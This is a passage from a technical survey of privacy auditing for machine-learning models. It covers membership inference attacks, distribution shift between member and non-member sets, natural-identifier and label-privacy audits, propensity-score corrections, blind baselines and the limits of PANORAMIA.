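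**A different corpus** is often the easiest source of non-members and tends to be the worst. Recent papers reported near-perfect attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, but almost all of them used members from one web-scale collection and non-members from another. Gomez argues in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* that this turns the task into recognising which collection an image came from. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks achieved high AUCs even between two sets of images that had the same membership status and differed only in their distribution.

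In some audits, members and non-members differ in both source and date. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) takes members from LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, and non-members from Flickr photographs released after 1 January 2025. It follows LAION-mi, a 2023 benchmark that *FiMMIA* (2025) found to be mostly free of distribution shift, but that finding cannot cover the later Flickr photographs.

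Auditors cannot always collect a representative sample for comparison. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* considers auditors who want to know whether a model was trained on harmful content, where legal and ethical restrictions may keep them from collecting such a sample.

**Generated records** come from a generative model trained on known members, as in PANORAMIA. The auditor can make as many as needed. They resemble the members closely but not perfectly, so this design also needs a baseline to account for the remaining difference.

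With all four sources, the auditor looks for whole records that resemble the members. Matching them is easier if the auditor keeps most of a record fixed and replaces only one part, drawing the replacement from a source that is known or easy to model.

### Natural identifiers

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings that already occur in training text. A typical example is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a file. An MD5 hash has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, and every such string is equally likely to anyone who does not know the file. Cryptocurrency addresses and shortened web addresses have similar properties. Programmers paste these strings into code and forum posts, which developers of language models collect for training.

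Because the format is known, an auditor can produce fresh strings that were just as likely to appear in the text as the real one. The audit has four steps:

1. search the training text for strings in known formats;
2. for each one, generate c − 1 fresh strings with the same format and capitalisation, and put each into the same surrounding text;
3. score all c versions with the finished model and rank them;
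4. count how often the real string comes first.

The surrounding text is the same in all c versions, so its topic, style and date cannot help the attack. The random process that produced the original string replaces the coin flip.

The calculation generalises the one-run limit from two candidates to c. If training is ε-DP (with δ = 0), the real string comes first with probability at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε).

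Over m identifiers, the attack is then no more likely to reach any given number of successes than a binomial variable with m trials and this success probability. With two candidates, the formula gives the usual e^ε/(1 + e^ε). With 32 candidates, a random guess is right 3% of the time, and for ε = 2 the best possible attack is right 19% of the time.

More candidates per identifier make each success stronger evidence. With 197 identifiers and two candidates each, an attack that never errs can establish an ε of at most about 4.2 at 95% confidence, compared with 7.6 with 32 candidates each. An auditor with few known members can therefore partly compensate by generating more alternatives. But more candidates also make the ranking task harder, and when δ is above 0, the bound must allow for more successes due to δ as the total number of candidates grows.

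Rossi and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning small Pythia models with DP-SGD on text containing 197 identifiers. The table gives their average lower bounds on ε at δ = 10⁻⁴ for the one-billion-parameter model.

| Proved limit on ε | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| none | 0.98 | 2.33 | 3.78 |

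The gain from more candidates is large in every row. The exact values deserve some caution because Rossi and colleagues ran two attacks and reported the better result, which is a form of selection. The bounds also use the definition of DP based on replacing a record, so they must be halved before they are compared with bounds for adding or removing one. Each identifier also appeared in 20 training passes over a small dataset, which encourages memorisation.

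Individual identifiers leak much less from pretrained models. On the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the loss attack separated real from fresh strings with an AUC of 0.72 for code from GitHub and 0.61 for posts from Hacker News. The AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 for Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and arXiv. No attack on OLMo-7B exceeded an AUC of 0.52 for any part of the training data. Privacy bounds from scores like these would be close to zero.

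The same scores can also be used to test whether a developer used a given dataset at all. Rossi and colleagues combine several attacks, compare each of 100 real identifiers with 127 fresh ones, and test whether the real ones rank higher or lower than expected by chance. The test detected every training subset they tried, with p-values below 0.01, and gave no false alarms on held-out text. Such a result is evidence that the developer trained on the dataset, but it does not provide a lower bound on ε.

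The method fails if the generator is even slightly wrong. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately gave the fresh strings the wrong capitalisation, the test falsely detected identifiers that the model had never seen, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴, compared with 0.98 for the correct generator. The search for identifiers can also pick up strings that have the right format but aren't random, such as one containing "0123456789". Rossi and colleagues filter these out with simple classifiers that have no access to the model, then check that the classifiers do no better than chance on the remaining strings.

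The supply of identifiers is uneven. Rossi and colleagues found 13,182 in the Pile's GitHub data and 16,989 in RefinedWeb, a large web collection within Dolma. The Pile's English Wikipedia has 85, its collection of Enron emails has four, and its books from Project Gutenberg have one. A medical dataset may contain no hashes. An audit with natural identifiers therefore mostly covers code and technical discussion. Its lower bound holds for the training algorithm, but a small bound is weak evidence of how well the model has memorized a private letter.

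For such datasets, Rossi and colleagues propose using other details as identifiers. They turned school mathematics problems into templates and drew new numbers for each, so that a problem about 48 clips became one about 46. After they fine-tuned a model on 100 of these problems, their test easily detected the training data. They had generated the training versions the same way as the alternatives, but in a real audit, a person would have chosen the original numbers, perhaps preferring round ones, and the auditor would have to model that preference.

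### Drawing alternative labels after training

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* replaces a different part of the record. Many models learn to predict an answer y, also called a label, from features x. In advertising, x might describe a user and an advertisement, and y records whether the user clicked. The auditor keeps x and draws an alternative answer from a second model, the proxy. The procedure is as follows:

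1. The owner trains the model as usual on records (x, y).
2. For each audit record, the auditor draws an alternative answer y′ from the proxy's predicted probabilities for x, and flips a fair coin.
3. The attacker sees x with the real answer if the coin lands heads and with y′ if it lands tails.
4. Using the trained model, the attacker guesses how each coin landed, or abstains.

These are real coin flips, made after training, and they don't require the owner to leave any record out of the training data. The proxy can be an earlier version of the same model if the owner retrains regularly on new data.

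The attack compares the probabilities that the trained model and the proxy give to the displayed answer. If the trained model's is much higher, the answer is probably the real one. The attack also favours records for which the proxy gave the displayed answer a low probability. When y′ equals y, the attacker sees the same answer however the coin lands, so a guess is right half the time regardless of what the model leaks.

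The coins do not remove every source of error, because the proxy's answers may differ from real ones in ways that have nothing to do with memorisation. The paper's theorem allows for this through a number τ, the largest total variation distance, over all audit records, between the true distribution of answers and the proxy's. For a yes-or-no answer, this is the gap between the true probability of "yes" and the predicted one. To test a claimed trade-off curve f, the auditor replaces it with

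g(s) = f(min(1, s + τ)),

and runs the f-DP calculation of Mahloujifar and colleagues with g. In effect, the attacker may do as well at a false positive rate of s as the original claim allows at s + τ. For a claim of μ = 1, the share of real answers that an attacker may detect at a 1% false positive rate rises from 9% to 15% when τ is 0.01.

This allowance greatly weakens the audit's lower bound on ε. τ is a share of all audit records, including those on which the attack abstains, so if the attack guesses on 1% of the records, a τ of 0.01 is as large as the entire set of guesses. In the paper's simulations, the bound was near zero once τ reached 0.01. Guessing on more records helps somewhat, but only 3% of the advertisements in the paper's main dataset received a click, and few proxies could predict every user's click probability to well within one percentage point.

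The paper therefore recommends setting τ to 0 if the proxy is the best predictor the auditor can train. It argues that an attacker with similar resources could not tell the proxy's answers from real ones without the audited model. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it weakens the guarantee. The audited model may predict better than the proxy, for example because it trained on more recent data. An attacker could then use the audited model to recognise real answers even on records the model never saw, and the audit would count this as leakage. The auditor could check for this by running the same attack on fresh records, where any success beyond chance must come from a weakness in the proxy.

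The experiments used algorithms with proved limits on label leakage, and set τ to 0. For CIFAR-10, the target model and the proxy each trained on a random half of the training images, and the audit used 10,000 records. For Criteo, a large dataset of advertising clicks, the proxy trained on one day's data and the target model on the next day's, and the audit used 200,000 records. The table gives the range of average lower bounds on ε across algorithms.

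| Dataset | Proved ε of 1 | Proved ε of 8 (Criteo) or 10 (CIFAR-10) | No proved limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43–0.90 | 1.86–2.22 | 2.13–2.53 |
| Criteo | 0.34–0.61 | 1.26–1.48 | 1.31–1.60 |

All the bounds are below the proved limits and similar to those from a membership inference attack that used held-out records on the same models. However, the audit results barely differ between a weak guarantee and none. The bounds are also slightly too high, because each is the highest of 100 computed with different numbers of guesses. With the number of guesses fixed at 1% of the records, the CIFAR-10 bounds fell by up to 0.18.

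Label privacy is weaker than full DP because it treats the features as public. A hospital's model could reveal who was in the dataset, along with every patient's name, age and test results, and still have perfect label privacy as long as it hid the diagnoses. A low bound on label leakage is therefore no evidence that the rest of the record is safe. A high bound is evidence that the algorithm also violates full DP, at least in its replacement form, because changing one label is a special case of replacing one record.

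In some applications, the label may be the only sensitive part of a record, such as a user's click or purchase in advertising data. Labels are also especially easy to memorise because they directly determine the loss, and a developer can leave a sensitive feature out of training but cannot leave out the label.

### When a held-out split does not match

An auditor with an official test set still needs to do all this, because the test set may not be a matched sample. Dataset builders design test sets to measure accuracy, and a split that suits that purpose can still be unsuitable for an audit.

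iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras, is a good example. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for studying distribution shift, offers an "in-distribution" test set for it, with photographs from the same cameras as the training set. The name suggests matched non-members. To build it, the benchmark's creators first set some camera locations aside, then split the photographs from the remaining locations by date, assigning dates at random to training, validation and test.

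Some locations had too few dates to appear in all three sets, so the creators then moved these locations to the training set. They also removed test photographs of any species that did not occur in the training set. Both steps make sense for testing how well a model handles familiar places and species, but in an audit they mean that certain backgrounds occur only among members. A classifier that recognises such a background can identify the photograph as a member without using the audited model, so the overlap condition fails for those photographs.

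Splitting by date causes a further problem because photographs from the same camera on the same day share the weather, light, vegetation and often the same animal. If the auditor's known records include several photographs from one day, their labels are not independent, as with several records from one patient. A classifier can also learn what the training days looked like.

Before relying on a split, an auditor should therefore find out which unit the developers randomised (photograph, day, camera or patient) and whether they moved or removed anything afterwards.

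### Near-duplicates

Randomising individual photographs would have avoided the shift between days. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), an earlier version of the benchmark, version 1.0, did this by assigning images from the training cameras uniformly at random to the training and test sets. These cameras take photographs in sequences, so nearly identical frames could end up in both sets.

Such near-duplicates have the opposite effect from distribution shift. Suppose a camera takes ten almost identical frames of a leopard, and a random split puts five of them in the training set. The model's loss will be low on all ten, and an attack cannot distinguish the five members from the five non-members. The audit remains valid because the frames were assigned at random, but its lower bound may be near zero even if the model has memorised the scene.

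That result is fair for a single frame, because removing one frame changes the model very little while four near-copies remain in the training data. But it is a poor measure of what the model reveals about the leopard, or about a patient whose scans are split between the members and non-members of a medical dataset. The same problem occurs in text when websites republish a news story or programmers copy a file between projects.

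Splitting by date reduces near-duplicates but does not eliminate them. *Accuracy on the Line* notes that some remain in the newer version of iWildCam, especially empty frames that the same camera took at similar times of day. In the older split, near-duplicates hide leakage. The newer split has fewer of them, but it assigns membership labels by day.

One solution is to treat each group as a single record. If the developers assigned whole days or whole patients at random, the auditor can make one guess per group, which restores the independence of the labels. The resulting bound describes the privacy of the group, because all its records entered training together. Dividing it by the number of records in the group gives a bound for a single record (with δ = 0). Ten training documents that contain the same hash also form a group, so a bound from guessing that hash must be divided by ten.

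The auditor can instead remove near-duplicates before the audit, but this can itself create a shift between the two lists. If the auditor discards every non-member that resembles a member and keeps all the members, common scenes such as empty frames disappear from the non-member list but stay on the member list, so an empty frame is almost certainly a member. It is safer to group near-identical records across both lists and drop every group with more than one record, regardless of membership.

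## Testing whether the two sets can be told apart without the model

Once the auditor has lists of members and non-members, they check for distribution shift by trying to tell the lists apart without using the audited model. If a classifier that sees only the records can do this, a membership inference attack could succeed by using the same differences between the records.

### How a model that ignores its data can fail an audit

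Cebere and colleagues illustrate the problem with a constant mechanism, a training algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same output. It satisfies DP with ε = 0 because no record can affect the output. Suppose the known members are books published before 2020 and the known non-members are books published after 2023. Vocabulary and topics changed in between, so a reader could sort most of the books correctly without the model. An audit that attributes these correct guesses to the model will wrongly reject the claim that ε = 0.

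The auditor can make this mistake without looking at dates. Suppose the algorithm discards its training data and returns a table of word frequencies compiled in 2019. The table gives newer words a low probability, so recent books have a higher loss and an ordinary loss attack does well. If the attack gets 950 of 1,000 guesses right, the one-run calculation gives a lower bound on ε of about 2.7. More data makes the error worse, since 9,500 correct guesses out of 10,000 give a bound of about 2.9. The confidence level doesn't protect against this error because it accounts only for chance, and the difference between old and new books is systematic.

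This is confounding by publication date. Confounding can also hide leakage, so a low uncorrected result is no more trustworthy than a high one. If the non-members are short and formulaic, the model predicts them easily, and their low loss may cancel out the effect of memorisation on the members' loss.

In medicine, the main worry is a confounder that nobody recorded. This is less of a problem for a privacy auditor, because the attack computes its score from the record and the model, and the auditor has the whole record. Copies elsewhere in the training data are an important exception. If the members come from popular websites that others often quote, the model may have seen their text many times, and the auditor may not be able to tell this from the text.

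### How the problem came to light in language-model benchmarks

In 2023, Shi and colleagues released WikiMIA, a benchmark for attacks on language models. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 onwards, so it can test attacks on any model trained between those dates. Several attacks did well on it.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub. They then kept the Wikipedia members and replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia was made. On the largest model, the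 AUC of the loss attack rose from 0.52 to 0.68. The best attack subtracts the loss under a second language model, which is meant to correct for how difficult each text is, yet its AUC rose the most, from 0.58 to 0.80. The model and the source of the members were the same in both tests, so the gains came from the choice of non-members.

Duan and colleagues attribute the gain to the later articles sharing less wording with the training data. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles also occur in its training data, compared with 14% for the later articles. They recommend comparing this percentage for candidate non-members with that for a held-out sample of the training corpus, which requires access to the corpus.

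Filtering can also create a shift between the two sets where none existed. Keeping only the held-out texts that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data raised the loss attack's AUC from 0.52 to 0.67 on Wikipedia and from 0.51 to 0.78 on medical papers.

Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the exact setups of earlier papers, so they did not claim that dates explained all of the earlier success. Near-random results on matched sets also do not prove that the models memorised nothing, because a held-out text that shares a third of its phrases with the training data is only partly new to the model.

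Three more critiques appeared in June 2024. One examined Min-K% Prob, the attack that Shi and colleagues had introduced along with WikiMIA. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested the attack on Pythia's original training and validation data and concluded that it distinguished time periods and did not detect membership.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" attacks that never query a model. One extracts the dates mentioned in a text, another trains a classifier on word counts, and a third searches for words or short phrases that occur far more often in members. They chose the clues on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Their attacks beat the best published result on all eight benchmarks they examined, including these six:

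| Benchmark | Clue used by the blind attack | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | word counts | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | word counts | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | years in citations | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | single words | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
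| Project Gutenberg books | phrases near the start of the file | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | strings of up to five characters | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

On WikiMIA, checking whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 or later was enough to reach a TPR of 52.3%. Success on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence of leakage, although these results do not prove that the published attacks relied on the same clues.

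Some of the benchmarks were attempts to avoid the problem. Meeus and colleagues (2023) chose non-members from March 2023, just after the training data ended, but their members included arXiv papers from every earlier year. A paper that cites nothing from 2022 or later is almost certainly old, and labelling every such paper a member was enough to identify 10.6% of members with no false positives. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) recognised this shift and built another benchmark that compared only February papers with March papers. Their best attack on it identified only 2.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The two months still differed somewhat, as March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a template for a conference with a deadline that month.

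The Gutenberg benchmark matched members and non-members by original publication date, but the non-members were added to the website later. By then, the site had changed the standard text at the start of each file, including a link whose ending went from ".htm" to ".html". A blind attack that ignored this formatting and used the text of the books still had a TPR of 16.6% at a 1% FPR.

Das and colleagues recommend abandoning these benchmarks and using models whose training data came from a random split instead. Besides the Pile, they suggest DataComp and DataComp-LM, two projects that trained models on random subsets of much larger web collections. Developers often filtered a subset before training on it, so an auditor must apply the same filter to the non-members.

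WikiMIA-24 uses later dates than WikiMIA but the same collection method, so it probably has the same shift, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). Generated records can also differ from real ones. When Cebere and colleagues repeated PANORAMIA's experiment with generated CIFAR-10 images, simple classifiers could separate them from real images with AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.98, although the generated images looked realistic.

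### Estimating the propensity score

Blind attacks reveal that two sets differ. To correct for the difference, the auditor also needs to know how strongly each record's content points to membership. The propensity score measures this:

π(x) = P(member | record x).

π(x) is the probability that a record x drawn from the audit set is a member, estimated before anyone consults the model. If the member and non-member sets are equal in size and come from the same distribution, π(x) is 0.5 for every record. If all the members predate 2020, π(x) is 0 for a book that mentions an event from 2024.

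Nobody knows the true scores, so the auditor estimates them with a classifier. Cebere and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Discard records at random from the larger set until both are the same size.
2. Convert each record into a list of numbers with an encoder, a pretrained model that has no connection to the audited one.
3. Split the records into five parts. Train a classifier on four of them to predict membership, then score the fifth. Repeat until every record has a score.
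4. Within each round, use part of the training data to turn the classifier's raw output into calibrated probabilities.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with other types of classifier.

If there is no shift between members and non-members, π(x) is 0.5 everywhere when the two sets are the same size, but 0.9 when there are nine members for every non-member. The score depends on how the auditor sampled the records, so an auditor who changes the audit set has to estimate it again.

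Cebere and colleagues represent each text by 1,024 numbers from BGE-M3, a public text encoder, and each image by 768 numbers from a vision model pretrained on ImageNet-21k. This lets simple classifiers detect differences in subject or style from a few thousand records. But an encoder designed to capture meaning may lose clues such as the difference between ".htm" and ".html", so it makes sense to add dates, lengths and character counts as features, or to run a separate classifier on the raw text.

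The features must not include the audited model's losses, predictions or internal representations. If the model has memorised its members so that their loss is close to zero, a classifier given the loss will assign them a propensity near 1. The correction will then remove real leakage as if it were distribution shift. The encoder could cause a milder version of this problem if it was trained on the same members or derives from the same earlier model as the audited model. The audit remains valid despite such errors, but it is weaker because they tend to make the privacy bound too low.

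Cebere and colleagues also leave out the labels the audited model learned to predict, such as the object in a photograph. This omission is riskier because a loss attack uses the label. If the non-members have more labelling errors than the members, their loss will be higher for a reason that a classifier given only the images cannot detect.

Cebere and colleagues compare linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, with classifiers that combine many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. If both kinds give similar results, it is somewhat reassuring that the finding does not depend on one method. An auditor who tries several classifiers and reports only the one that gives the highest privacy bound is choosing the method based on its result, which is the same problem as choosing a threshold that way.

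Step 3 uses cross-fitting, which means that no classifier scores a record it trained on. Otherwise, a flexible classifier could memorize which records were members, and the test could show a shift even between identical populations. Any scaling or compression of the features also has to be fitted without the records being scored.

Related records should stay in the same part of the split. On BookMIA, Das and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.91 when excerpts by the same author could appear in both the training and test data. It could, for example, learn the names of characters and recognise them in another excerpt. When they kept each author's excerpts together, the AUC fell to 0.80. The lower figure better measures how the two populations differ, and the drop suggests that the membership labels within a book are not independent.

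A classifier is calibrated if, among the records it scores at 0.8, about 80% are members. Many classifiers rank records well but give probabilities that are too extreme or too cautious. Two common remedies convert raw outputs into probabilities, one with an S-shaped curve and the other with a flexible curve that never decreases. On one set of generated images, calibration reduced a random forest's average error from roughly 5% to about 1%. Errors near 0 and 1 matter most because small changes in score there greatly change the odds, from 99 to 1 at a score of 0.99 to 999 to 1 at 0.999. Auditors should not pull such scores back towards 0.5 to make them look more reasonable, since they are direct evidence that the two sets overlap poorly.

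### Reading the AUC and the histogram

The classifier's AUC measures how well the propensity scores separate the two sets. The table gives four comparisons by Cebere and colleagues, with the share of the audit set that still counts after correction.

| Members and non-members | AUC | Share that still counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia text and text from a generator | 0.64–0.68 | 60–70% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs and images from a diffusion model | 0.64–0.68 | 55–70% |
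| iWildCam training set and "in-distribution" test set | up to 0.85 | as low as 14% |
| Enron emails and TREC emails | about 0.98 | 2% |

With small audit sets, a classifier can appear to separate members from non-members by chance. If 100 members and 100 non-members come from the same distribution, the classifier's AUC on held-out records exceeds about 0.57 one time in 20. With 10,000 of each, that threshold falls to about 0.51. An auditor with a small set may therefore miss a real difference between members and non-members.

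A mild difference across all records can also give the same AUC as an extreme difference in some of them. If 70% of members and 30% of non-members are written in British English, and nothing else separates them, every record has a propensity of 0.7 or 0.3, and the AUC is 0.70. If instead 40% of members contain a copyright notice that no non-member has, and the records are otherwise alike, the AUC is again 0.70. But the members with the notice have a propensity of 1 and can contribute nothing to the audit, while all other records have a propensity of about 0.38.

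A histogram of the propensity scores, drawn separately for members and non-members, shows which case applies. If both groups cluster around 0.5, the classifier detects little difference between the sets. Two wide humps that overlap in the middle suggest a shift that the auditor can correct. Spikes at 0 and 1 consist of records whose content is enough to identify them as members or non-members.

### Why a weak classifier proves little

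A low AUC may mean that the sets match, or that the classifier failed to detect a difference. LAION-MI is a good example because its creators tried hard to remove the shift. Its members are image captions from LAION, a collection scraped from the web, and its non-members are captions from LAION's multilingual counterpart, translated into English. The creators applied LAION's own image filter to the non-members, trained a classifier to separate the two sets, and kept a subset on which it did poorly on average. A plot of the main directions of variation then showed two closely matching clouds of points.

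Das and colleagues looked at individual characters instead. The non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space on screen, occurred in 0.3% of member captions but in no non-member captions, because the translation model could not produce it. A few Cyrillic letters were also much more common among members. Their blind attack combined such clues and found 8.9% of members at a 1% FPR.

A shift in so few records can invalidate an audit. If the remaining captions were indistinguishable, the AUC would be only 0.54. But in an audit with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attack could guess "member" for the captions with these clues and abstain on the rest. It would be right on 890 of 990 guesses, which gives a lower bound on ε of about 2.0 without using the model. Attacks that guess only where their confidence is highest are especially likely to exploit such outliers.

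A well-calibrated classifier can still miss differences between members and non-members. A classifier that gives every record a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on balanced sets, though it has learned nothing. Calibration only means that the scores are right on average for the features the classifier uses. For example, a classifier that ignores individual characters may give a caption with a Cyrillic letter a score of 0.5 when its true propensity is about 0.9.

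These errors are more dangerous than those from including the model's losses because they make the correction too small and can push the privacy bound above the true value. An auditor should therefore use several strong classifiers, search separately for rare clues, and report the TPR at a low FPR along with the AUC.

### Overlap and the impossibility result

Even a perfect estimate of the propensity score is useless if every score is 0 or 1, because the model's output then cannot change the probability that a record is a member. If the model comes from an ε-DP algorithm, its output can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, this can raise the probability of membership from 50% to 73%, which is easy to detect over many records. If the record's content already makes membership 99% likely, the output can raise this only to 99.6%.

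Even and colleagues state the overlap condition in its usual form, which requires every record to have a propensity strictly between 0 and 1. Cebere and colleagues use an approximate version, which requires at least a fraction 1 − δ_DS of the members, and of the non-members, to have a propensity between η and 1 − η, for some η between 0 and ½ and some small δ_DS. For example, with η = 0.1 and δ_DS = 0.01, at least 99% of each set must have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

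They compare two algorithms to show what happens without overlap. In the earlier example, the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023.

- Algorithm A ignores its training data. It returns a program that outputs 1 for any book from before 2020 and 0 for any other book.
- Algorithm A′ returns a program that outputs 1 for any book from before 2020, and also for any later book in its training data.

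| Book | Output under A | Output under A′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known member, before 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| Known non-member, after 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| Book from after 2023 in the training data | 0 | 1 |

A has an ε of 0, while A′ has an infinite ε because anyone can find out with certainty whether it trained on a particular book from 2024. But the auditor has no book of the third kind, and the two programs behave identically on all the others. If the training data contains only books from before 2020, as in the proof by Cebere and colleagues, the programs behave identically on every possible book.

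An audit that is valid at 95% confidence wrongly rejects the claim that A has an ε of 0 at most 5% of the time. The evidence from A′ is the same, so the audit also rejects that claim about A′ at most 5% of the time. The auditor therefore reports a lower bound of 0 for A′ at least 95% of the time, even though A′ provides no privacy. A stronger attack or more books of the same two kinds would not help.

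The proof covers one specially constructed algorithm, so it does not show that every leak is undetectable without overlap. A model that completes a random 32-character hash from a known member gives strong evidence of memorisation, even if all the non-members are from another decade. As in audits with natural identifiers, the relevant comparison is with the same document containing a different hash, which does overlap with the member. The auditor cannot, however, learn about leakage by comparing old books with new ones.

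### Enron against TREC

The Pile contains emails from the energy company Enron. Hayes and colleagues used emails from the TREC spam corpus as a comparison when estimating how easily someone could extract the Enron emails from Pythia models. Cebere and colleagues examined whether the two collections could serve as members and non-members in a privacy audit.

They randomly drew 15,223 Enron emails to match the number from TREC, ran both sets through an encoder, and trained five classifiers to tell them apart. All five separated the sets almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.977 and 0.982. Their probabilities were well calibrated, with average errors of about 1% or less, so overconfidence did not explain the separation.

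Even with the classifier that found the most overlap, 36.8% of the scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99. After weighting for overlap, the 15,223 Enron emails carried only as much information as 297. An uncorrected audit would have shown strong leakage, but the corrected lower bound was 0. This isn't evidence that Pythia protects the Enron emails, because with these non-members the audit would probably have returned 0 even if Pythia leaked them.

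The Enron emails in the Pile's validation and test sets would be a better match, but there are few of them, and some may quote or reply to emails in the training set.

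## Comparing the attack with a baseline that never sees the model

A classifier that never sees the model can reveal a shift between members and non-members. It can also serve as a baseline, so that the auditor counts only the attack's advantage over it as leakage. PANORAMIA (Kazmi et al., NeurIPS 2024) was the first full audit method built on this comparison. It creates its own non-members with a generative model, so the auditor needs only the finished model and part of its training data.

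PANORAMIA's result is not a lower bound on ε, and Cebere and colleagues have since superseded it with a correction that can produce one. Their global correction includes PANORAMIA as a special case. The comparison is still worth understanding in detail because its weak point is a problem for every observational audit.

### Generating non-members and training two classifiers

In the first phase, the auditor trains a generator on some of the known members and sets the others aside for the audit. For CIFAR-10, Kazmi and colleagues trained the image generator StyleGAN2 on 10,000 of the audited model's 50,000 training images. For text, they audited GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles cut into chunks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). They fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-2 on 35% of those chunks to use as the generator, and prompted it with another 15%.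 It wrote eight continuations of each prompt, all 64 tokens long so that length could not be used to tell generated text from real text.

A generator's output can also resemble its training data too closely. If it copies a training record, the resulting "non-member" is really a member, the audited model has a low loss on it, and the audit understates the leakage. Kazmi and colleagues therefore made the text generator choose each token from the 200 most likely ones, which adds variety.

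In the second phase, the auditor trains two classifiers to tell members from generated records:

- the **attack** receives the record and the audited model's loss on it;
- the **baseline** receives the record but nothing from the audited model.

For the test, the auditor pairs each remaining member with a generated record and flips a coin to decide which of the two to include. Although the flips are random, a classifier may still be able to tell how a coin landed from the record alone, so the calculation has to allow for this.

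### Closeness and the two tests

Kazmi and colleagues describe the generator's quality with a number c. Let P_D(x) be the probability of record x under the members' distribution and P_G(x) its probability under the generator. The generator is c-close if, for every x,

P_G(x) ≥ e^(−c) · P_D(x).

A perfect generator has c = 0. If a generator instead produces a perfect image half the time and random noise otherwise, every real image is half as likely under the generator as it should be, so c = ln 2, or about 0.69. A generator that never produces some type of real record has an infinite c, however good the rest of its output is.

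The condition limits how rarely the generator may produce realistic records, but not how much noise it may add. Anyone can recognise noise as generated, so correct "non-member" guesses would prove nothing about the model's privacy. PANORAMIA therefore counts only "member" guesses.

Before anyone looks at a test record, the odds that it is a member are 1 to 1. Its content can multiply these odds by at most P_D(x)/P_G(x), which is at most e^c. The output of an ε-DP algorithm can multiply them by at most e^ε more. The binomial test from one-run audits therefore applies twice. If a classifier makes r "member" guesses, the chance that v or more are right is at most

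- P[Binomial(r, e^c/(1 + e^c)) ≥ v] for the baseline;
- P[Binomial(r, e^(c+ε)/(1 + e^(c+ε))) ≥ v] for the attack.

Inverting the first test gives a lower bound on c, and inverting the second gives a lower bound on c + ε. PANORAMIA reports the second bound minus the first, or 0 if the difference is negative.

Each test has a 2.5% chance of error, so both bounds hold with 95% confidence. To allow for choosing the best threshold, PANORAMIA divides the permitted chance of error by the number of thresholds. This is one of the corrections that Dorseuil and colleagues consider valid. With 10,000 thresholds, it makes the allowance for sampling error less than twice as large.

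### Why the difference is not a lower bound

Suppose each classifier makes so many "member" guesses that sampling error is negligible. The baseline is right on 90% of its guesses and the attack on 95%. Odds of 9 to 1 give c ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.197, and odds of 19 to 1 give c + ε ≥ ln 19 ≈ 2.944. PANORAMIA would report the difference, about 0.75.

Now suppose that the true values are c = 2.94 and ε = 0. Both bounds are correct, since c is at least 2.20 and c + ε is exactly 2.94. But the reported leakage of 0.75 is entirely wrong, since ε is 0. The generated records were easier to recognise than the baseline's accuracy suggested, and the subtraction left that shortfall in the result as leakage. A baseline that was right 93% of the time would have lowered the result to 0.36, and one that was right 95% of the time would have lowered it to 0.

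To get a valid bound on ε, the auditor would have to subtract an upper bound on c. Kazmi and colleagues suggest looking for such an upper bound, but no classifier can provide it, because a classifier that fails to separate members from non-members may just be weak.

An attack can beat the baseline even when the model leaks nothing, because the model's loss can help to identify generated records whether or not the model trained on the real ones. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested this on GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. With human-written Wikipedia text as non-members, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.66. When they replaced the non-members with continuations written by another model, Llama 3.1, the AUC fell to 0.20. The generated text looked more like training data than the actual training data did in 80% of comparisons,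 because language models tend to write text that other language models predict well.

An auditor who applied the loss attack to these generated non-members would find no leakage. PANORAMIA's attack is a trained classifier, so it can learn the opposite rule, that a very low loss indicates generated text, and then do well for a reason unrelated to memorisation. The direction of the error also depends on the attack. An attack that divides the loss by the text's compressed size had an AUC of 0.62 with human-written non-members and 0.96 with non-members generated by Llama 2.

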